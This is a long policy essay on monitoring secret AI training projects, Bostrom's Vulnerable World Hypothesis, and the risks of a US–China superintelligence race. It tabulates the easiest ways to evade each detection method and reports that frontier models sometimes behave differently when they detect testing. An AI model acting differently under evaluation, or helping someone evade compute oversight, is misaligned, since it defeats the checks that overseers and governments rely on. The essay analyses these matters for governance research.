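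A project that rents its chips appears in a cloud provider's records. The provider can verify the customer's identity and owners, record how many chips the customer rents and for how long, and look for the steady, heavy traffic between chips that is typical of training. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but never made the rule final. Since November 2026, its rule on remote access has required some providers to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company. A customer can evade such checks by using shell companies to rent a few dozen chips from each of twenty providers. Only someone who could see all twenty providers' records would notice, so effective checks would need a shared database of who is computing what.

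Power and satellite data can reveal unregistered sites. Analysts look for new substations and cooling equipment in satellite pictures, then check planning permits and electricity contracts. This already works for the largest data centres, which Epoch AI tracks from public sources. The European Union also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, although the purpose is to inform efficiency policy. Smaller sites are easy to confuse with cryptocurrency mines or cold stores, and looking closer raises legal problems. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents needed a warrant to point a heat detector at a house where they suspected someone was growing cannabis under lamps, although a warehouse has weaker legal protection than a home.

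Insiders can report things that outside sensors can't detect, such as the purpose of a run. SB 53 protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a voluntary plan to place outside evaluators in the company who would report incidents. Larger teams are much more likely to produce a report. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a project, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent for a team of 200 but only about 10 per cent for a team of 10. Replacing engineers with AI agents would therefore reduce the number of people who could report a project.

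Interception is the most intrusive method. An agency collects messages, searches them for signs of a project and investigates the people who sent them. The NSA can collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant for each person, while listening to Americans at home generally requires a court order. A language model can read nearly all of the collected messages, whereas staff once had to choose whose to read. Anthropic's contracts forbid using its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but an agency could use another company's model or an open-weight one.

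| Method | In use by December 2026 | Still a proposal | Easiest way to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Sales records, export licences | Compulsory tracking of exported chips, and any full domestic registry | Use chips sold before it began |
| Cloud customer checks | Checks for Chinese ownership under the November rule | General identity checks, a shared database | Split the work among providers |
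| Power and satellite data | Tracking of large sites, European energy reports | Searching electricity records for AI training | Stay small, or share a building |
| Insider reports | Legal protection in California | Permanent inspectors in every large developer | Keep the team small and loyal |
| Interception | Spying on foreigners, warrants at home | Automated reading of domestic messages to find AI projects | Meet in person |

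### How small a dangerous project could become

A chip that can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations per second spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable figure for useful work. Over 90 days, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. A government could find that.

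However, developers keep learning to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They measured how much models trained by the same method improved with extra compute, and attributed the rest of the progress to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold.

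| Time | Chips needed, threefold gain a year | Chips needed, sixfold gain a year | Power, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| After one year | 10,700 | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
| After two years | 3,600 | 900 | 1.25 MW |

If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the sixfold rate cuts the cost of the run from about $210 million to $6 million in two years. A group could also use about 220 chips instead of 900 by running them for a year rather than 90 days.

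The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three families of Meta's Llama models that Ho and colleagues used, the yearly gain ranged from none at all to fiftyfold. With a fiftyfold gain, the project would need only 13 chips after two years, while with no gain it would still need 32,000. They also had to assume that small runs benefit from new methods as much as large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help large runs more, and gives an invented example of a technique that saves a tenth of the computation at 10²⁰ operations and gives a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. This objection is weaker here because the run with 900 chips would still use almost 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the large end of the example. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so a secret project with access to a stronger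 model's answers could need fewer chips than any of these figures.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic provided evidence that the thresholds are already out of date. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

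backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called the news very bad for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would bring this down to 10²⁶. If so, a project to match Anthropic's best models would still be large enough to find in late 2026, while one to match its middling models would not.

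### Who would have to be watched

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is enough for at most 690 projects of 32,000 each, or about 24,000 projects of 900 each. Nobody uses all the world's chips for secret projects, but these figures show how much the search grows as projects get smaller. A government looking for projects of 32,000 chips can watch a few dozen companies and their largest buildings, while one looking for projects of 900 has to watch universities, hospitals, banks, film studios and the thousands of ordinary customers who rent part of a big data centre.

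The search is harder still if the 900 chips are spread across several sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 chips at a time across three continents, with the sites exchanging updates only occasionally. The run used about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it did not show that dispersed training was practical for frontier models. But the compute a project needs falls every year, which brings it closer to what these methods can handle.

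Open-weight models extend the problem beyond training. Someone who downloads one can run or alter it on a few chips, and the download looks like any other large file. To catch every hobbyist, a government would have to inspect what people do on their own computers. Stopping the original developer from publishing the weights would be far easier, but a government can stop only developers within its reach, and the best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese.

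### Replies to the arithmetic

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a reason to worry less. Better methods let more people reach a given capability, but they also let the richest developers reach a higher one. When a small group can train the equivalent of today's best model, the leading companies will have something stronger, and defenders can use it. This reasoning holds for hacking, where old attack tools lose value as software improves. It offers little reassurance about a model that helps someone make a disease, because a better model does not make the virus less deadly. A large developer may also have only a year or two to discover the new danger, warn others and build a defence before the small group catches up.

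Control of chips at their source seems more promising. Even a project that needs only 900 chips has to obtain them, and a handful of factories make nearly all of them. A government that registered every new chip at sale would not have to search homes for them. But the registry would miss chips already in use. If the world's stock doubles every nine months, today's chips will be an eighth of it after 27 months. Yet at a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, each of those old chips will do the work of 56 of today's, provided it still runs. An unregistered stock therefore becomes more dangerous even as its share shrinks, which is a strong argument for starting a registry early if a government intends to have one.

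Governments could also strengthen defences against what a bad model might do. They could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders, pay for faster vaccines and help hospitals repair their software. These measures also protect against open-weight models and foreign projects, and they work without anyone knowing who trained which model. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on them, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. Better defences also do little about a system that acts against its own developers' intentions. They are still worth having, because each danger they remove lets a government raise its threshold for surveillance.

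Perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, might identify dangerous models more accurately than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate. Kaplan points out that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. It is also less useful for finding secret projects, because someone must already have the model to measure its perplexity.

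### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The best-known argument for accepting surveillance on this scale is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, or helpful, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that drawing it would almost certainly bring devastation unless the world first became much better at policing and at cooperation between states. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

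The part of his argument that leads to surveillance has five premises:

1. Invention may at some point make mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups.
2. In any large population, a few people will want to cause it, whatever the punishment.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent this by halting research, hiding the information, withholding the materials or improving people's motives.
4. Only policing that catches people while they are still preparing would then be enough.
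5. The warning may be too short to build such policing after the invention appears.

To support the first, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that setting one off would be hard. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that no black ball exists, though he does not claim that one does.

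The second premise depends on large numbers. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, the world has about 8,000 such people. Halving their number would hardly help if a few were enough. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is an assumption. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. People who want to cause harm also need the means. If only one person in 100,000 could assemble 900 chips and a capable team, and ability were unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both motive and means would be 0.08. If one in 1,000 could do it, the number would be 8.

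AI currently fits the third premise badly. Glass and batteries are everywhere, while advanced chips are expensive, use a lot of power and are made by only a few companies. Bostrom accepts that restricting materials works well when they are scarce. His argument becomes stronger as the number of chips required falls, and it is strongest for open-weight models, because the main thing needed to run one is a file of weights that anyone can download.

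Bostrom illustrates the fourth premise with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, such a system could cover the whole world for under 1 per cent of global output. For the fifth premise, he imagines that a laboratory publishes a result and, the following week, a blogger explains how anyone could use it to kill millions. A government would then have days or hours to respond, so he suggests that it might build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it unused.

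Bostrom presents all this as one consideration in favour of surveillance and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the harm. He suggests beginning with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and customer checks by their suppliers, although people often cite the Panopticon as his recommendation. The equivalents for AI would be chip registries and cloud checks, which are much less intrusive than cameras around people's necks.

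### Abuse, mistakes and permanence

A government that can find every secret AI project can also find journalists' sources, opposition groups and companies whose owners have angered the president. Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Officials also decide which projects count as unsanctioned, so they could refuse permission to a critic and approve a reckless project run by a friend or by the army. This surveillance does not make the state's own AI safe, and removing competitors may remove the people best able to notice faults in that AI.

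False alarms become much more common as the search widens. Suppose ten secret projects exist and a detection system is 99 per cent accurate, so that it flags 99 per cent of real projects and 1 per cent of innocent users. If it watches 700 large sites, it will flag about 17, of which 10 will be real projects. If it watches a million computer users, it will flag about 10,000 people to find the same 10, so 999 of every 1,000 suspects will be innocent. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of several cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. This system would flag ten times as many innocent people for each real project, without any city having been lost. Even if a government used the alerts only to decide whom to investigate, it would still have to question 10,000 people about their computing.

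Mass collection may also find little. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA gathered records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. AI projects leave more physical evidence than phone calls do, so this precedent is stronger evidence against interception than against chip registries.

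Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, which shows that a democracy can dismantle such a system, though it took about 14 years and a leak by the contractor Edward Snowden. A search for AI projects would be harder to end because falling compute requirements would give officials a new reason to widen it every year. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold tied to that capability would drop from 32,000 chips to about 900 in two years, without any change in the law's purpose.

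Bostrom answers that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic, and that engineers could design it so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone sees a record. A chip registry, for example, could keep locations sealed until a court ordered their release. Neither answer helps much in a country without independent bodies. Even in countries that have them, a government that treats AI as an emergency will be tempted to leave them out, as the United States did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

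These objections are stronger against some methods than others. Registering large purchases of specialised chips affects few buyers, mostly companies, and reveals little about anyone's private life. There is a good case for it even if the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is false. Reading everyone's messages to find a few small projects would affect everyone and produce mostly false alarms, so justifying it would require much stronger evidence of danger than anyone had published by December 2026.

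### Suppression at home and inspection between states

Domestic surveillance and international inspection can use the same satellites and chip records, but they have different targets. In domestic surveillance, a government monitors its citizens and exempts itself. It can search a building with a warrant, seize the chips and prosecute the owners without foreign consent. Under an inspection agreement, states let outside inspectors check government projects, including military ones. The inspectors cannot arrest anyone and can see only what the agreement allows.

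Bostrom's argument requires both, because a government may be the one running the dangerous project. He cites the race to build superintelligence as a danger that comes from powerful actors with strong incentives rather than from lone fanatics. He doubts that domestic surveillance would do much about such dangers, and thinks it could make them worse by giving states more control over the people and resources they use against each other. In the scenario, states barely cooperate but can still police their own populations, so they might shut down a university's experiment while running far larger projects of their own.

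Such a crackdown would give a rival little evidence of restraint. If the United States closed every unauthorised American project, China could reasonably conclude that Washington was gathering the country's chips and researchers for a project of its own. Inspectors in the largest data centres would provide better evidence, and they would not need information about hobbyists.

Inspectors can still miss what a state hides from them. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been secretly pursuing nuclear weapons while the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared material. Governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that gave the agency wider access, though only in countries that accepted it. Inspectors could miss hidden AI sites in the same way, and a complete record of where chips went would be one of their few ways to notice that some were missing. Rehman uses this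 argument to support requiring the Commerce Department to keep such a record, which the Chip Security Act leaves optional. Each year of sales without one leaves more chips that police and foreign inspectors cannot account for.

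## The dangers of such a world and the ways out of it

A government that cannot account for its rival's chips has to guess what they are for, and it may race out of fear. The main objection to this scenario is that racing to superintelligence makes a state less safe even if it gets there first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this objection to supporters of an American crash programme, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar case to scholars of international relations.

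### An argument from the racers' own premises

Katzke and Futerman ask what else follows from two beliefs that a supporter of racing needs, without trying to show that superintelligence is near. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Without that advantage, coming second is tolerable. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. A supporter needs this belief because America has nobody to race against if China has not understood what is at stake.

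They conclude from these beliefs that a national project must pass three barriers in turn. It has to avoid provoking a war, keep control of what it builds, and preserve the political system it was meant to defend. A government with an 80 per cent chance of passing each barrier would have only a 51 per cent chance of passing all three.

The argument applies only to people who believe AI could give a country a decisive advantage. Someone who instead expects AI to spread gradually through the economy can support ordinary competition with China, and Katzke and Futerman don't object to that. Rendall and colleagues assume less, because they think fear of a decisive advantage could cause a war even if the fear were mistaken. The three risks they discuss are losing the race, war and losing control of AI.

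### War between great powers

If an American superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the attack might be limited to hacking, conventional strikes on data centres or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that Washington would not answer with all-out nuclear war. They consider three ways to avoid this and find each one wanting:

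- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then America has no reason to race.
- America might hide the project, but it would need too many chips, too much power and too many people.
- China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. America loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal the project's results, but stopping them leaves Beijing with fewer options short of force.

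The best reply is that nuclear deterrence would still hold back the attacker. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The danger of an attack would therefore be greatest late in a race, because the evidence would be clearest then and there would be the least time to negotiate.

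They also describe routes to war that don't require superintelligence. Faster weapons pressure governments to automate decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win the same war. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. AI could also help keep the peace by improving intelligence and treaty monitoring. There is historical evidence about miscalculation and arms races in general, but nobody has yet observed a crisis between two states with AI of this kind.

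### Loss of control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the belief in a decisive advantage makes the danger worse in two ways. First, a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. Second, the advantage would have to appear quickly, since slow progress would give rivals time to copy the project or stop it. Rapid progress leaves less time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one.

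Supporters of racing can argue that military developers have their own reasons to solve the problem, since no army wants a weapon that disobeys, but those reasons help only with faults the developers notice. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. This is evidence about current models, and it doesn't establish how a superintelligence would behave. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this is expert opinion about something nobody has seen.

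A government might recognise the danger of racing to build superintelligence and still race. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build it and expose everyone else to the 10 per cent risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 per cent would make restraint the better choice. The case against racing therefore depends on whether an agreement could achieve such a cut, as well as on the dangers of racing.

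Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Convincing them that it is real would reduce the danger of losing control but might increase the danger of preventive war.

### Concentrated power at home

The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Just as soldiers can refuse an illegal order, a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out those principles takes public debate as well as engineering, and a secret race allows little debate. Katzke and Futerman suspect that even a well-designed superintelligence might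 be incompatible with democracy.

Rendall and colleagues spend only about a sentence on the danger that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the country. This danger deserves more attention because it would remain even if the United States won the race, avoided war and kept control of its AI.

A national AI project might give a president more control over the country than nuclear weapons do, because AI might be able to read citizens' messages and replace officials who refuse to cooperate. Defenders of such a project can point out that American presidents have commanded enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world for decades without using them to seize power, but nuclear weapons are poor tools for governing. The August 2026 ruling against part of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic is some evidence that American institutions can still restrain the government over AI. However,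 that dispute was public, and judges can do little about a project if they don't know it exists.

### A democratic lead or parity

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essays. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety when the most dangerous stage arrives, while two evenly matched countries can't risk a pause. The leading country can then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. If an authoritarian state won instead, superintelligence might make its rule permanent.

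Rendall and colleagues share the fear of permanent authoritarian rule but doubt the plan. The plan assumes that China would not attack first, and that China would afterwards accept American terms or lose a war without doing more damage than America could bear. It also assumes that Washington would be willing to let its lead shrink to make time for safety work. The evidence from 2026 on that last point is discouraging. When Trump and Xi met in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

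African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* estimates that China is seven months behind the United States, or 2.7 per cent in model performance. It argues that near parity is better because neither power can then impose rules on the other. It relies on a comparison with nuclear weapons, which a state used in war only when no other state had them. After the Soviet Union caught up, it and the United States later built a system of treaties and inspections.

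The history of nuclear arms control gives this argument some support. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But that agreement came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test and ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already opened in 1957, well before parity.

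AI parity may also be less stable than nuclear parity. Each nuclear power could retaliate after an attack, whereas a developer seven months behind has no such protection if one sudden advance decides the outcome. In several race models, close rivals also take the greatest risks. Parity may help two governments agree on fair terms, but fear of a new American model seems to have prompted the AI talks at the May 2026 summit. The Cairo Review says AI was on the agenda primarily because of Anthropic's Mythos.

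### MIRI's ratings

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rated four possible responses to advanced AI on four risks. One of these risks, "bad lock-in", is that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
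| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch government | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, based mainly on reasoning from the paper's own descriptions of each response. The paper attaches no probabilities to them, so "high" may mean something different for war than for loss of control. The paper also favours a halt. Its low ratings for a halt assume that governments have managed to put one in place, and it lists the difficulty of doing so separately, among the drawbacks.

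The ratings are most useful for showing how reducing one risk can raise others. Moving from a light touch to a national project reduces the risk of misuse, because fewer people can obtain the models, but raises the risks of war and lock-in. The scenario combines national projects with threats of sabotage, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high for both.

### How the measures affect one another

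Secrecy protects a project from spies but also hides its accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. By contrast, in August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on a hacking incident that involved its AI agents and the company Hugging Face, and the independent evaluator METR published its own investigation. A secret state project would probably have published neither, leaving other developers to discover the same fault for themselves.

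A government can keep most of a project secret and still share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because neither country wanted the other to launch a weapon by accident. The same reasoning should apply to methods for controlling AI, except where a method would also make the rival's AI more capable.

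State control would probably protect model weights better than most companies do, but a frightened rival that could no longer spy on the project might consider force sooner. This argument is plausible but untested, because no state has yet taken control of a frontier developer.

Export controls can make safety measures look hostile. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic too often merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that America should keep a decisive lead over China. If Washington treats AI only as something to deny China, Beijing may see every safety standard as a possible way to exclude China. Controls also appear to provoke retaliation. China banned mineral exports to the United States a day after new chip controls in December 2024. But controls don't prevent talks. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the same week the United States tightened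 chip restrictions.

Travel restrictions threaten contacts between scientists, which have sometimes helped governments trust one another. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together Soviet and Western scientists to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that foreigners could monitor tests from Soviet soil. The Soviet Union restricted travel throughout this period, so exit permits alone don't end such contacts. But permits let officials choose who attends, and a researcher whose family must stay at home may speak less freely. It is still unclear whether China's 2026 travel rules have harmed work on AI safety.

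Each measure could also lead to others. A country that can't buy chips has more reason to steal model weights. The victim responds by moving its models to guarded sites and watching its staff, and the thief then knows less about what the victim is building. The "Arms Race" scenario follows roughly this path. By late 2026 governments had taken some of these steps, but nobody had shown that one caused the next.

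### Narrow agreements and the US–China dialogue

The easiest way to reduce the danger is an agreement that helps both sides and requires no inspections. The United States and China were trying to reach one in 2026. According to Fudan University, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to government talks during Trump's visit to China in May 2026.

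*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say little.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also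 expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

If an American company's test agent broke into a Chinese network by mistake, an incident channel could let Washington explain before Beijing retaliated. The channel would help only if Beijing answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

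After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would let a drone swarm choose its own targets once a person had started the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

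None of these steps limits how capable either country's AI may become, so they could make an accidental war less likely without slowing the race.

### Verified limits and the companies' proposals

Limits on capability would do more, but each side would have to check that the other was keeping to them. Katzke and Futerman, like Vaynman and Volpe, doubt that arms control can work for AI in general, because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance would also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because they expect a superintelligence project to use the very largest data centres and to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

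That hope looked weaker by late 2026. Companies train models and serve customers on similar chips, and developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged in a footnote that distributed training or better algorithms could make control harder.

They also argue that inspections need not be perfect. In their example, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. With an apparent slip in their table corrected, a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. In the worked game above, that threshold was 64 per cent when the risk of catastrophe was 30 per cent. How good inspections have to be therefore depends heavily on how much worse a government thinks a race would be than mutual restraint.

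American company leaders proposed limits of their own in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in. The law would let the government block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

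On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford tests and evaluators more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. A company's motives also don't determine whether its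 proposal would make AI safer.

China is a more serious difficulty for a law that binds only American developers. If the American lead is seven months, and Chinese developers don't wait too, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up about 30 to 40 per cent of it. Three such waits could use up nearly all of it. Amodei's plan therefore makes most sense as a way to use the lead for safety, or as a first step towards rules that China also accepts. The Cairo Review reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested using the American lead to build an international system that could include China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. By early December 2026 neither government had agreed to verified limits on AI capability.

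### A moratorium

An international moratorium would stop frontier development until researchers could show that it was safe to continue. Barnett and Scher think this might take decades. They don't expect governments to agree to a moratorium yet, so they propose first building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous projects everywhere if governments later decide to. Countries could support building it even if they disagreed about when to use it.

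Such a system would need much of the chip tracking and inspection that verified limits need, and for longer. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a moratorium might gain time but not be permanent. Barnett and Scher also admit that somebody could use the off switch for authoritarian ends. They propose that several countries enforce it together, which requires cooperation that this scenario lacks.

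### Victory or a return to commerce

The rivalry could also end with one side winning. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. But the Soviet Union collapsed largely from within, and its rivals did not have to disarm it. A victory through superintelligence would have to overcome all three of Katzke and Futerman's barriers. The American nuclear monopoly is a discouraging precedent, since it lasted only four years and did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept international control.

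Governments could instead return AI to ordinary commerce by lifting some export controls, letting researchers travel and leaving companies to compete, while keeping the most dangerous military uses secret. There were small signs of this in 2026. The US government withdrew its order against Anthropic's models after 18 days and still allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Bessent said America wanted to "de-risk" its trade with China without cutting it off.

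Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right, less alarm in Washington would reduce the risk of war. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because companies also race. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of both loss of control and misuse as high under light-touch government, and expect officials to step in again once AI affects national security. A return to commercial development would therefore last longer if governments kept the incident channel and some shared safety rules, so that they did not go straight back to emergency orders when the next dangerous model appeared.
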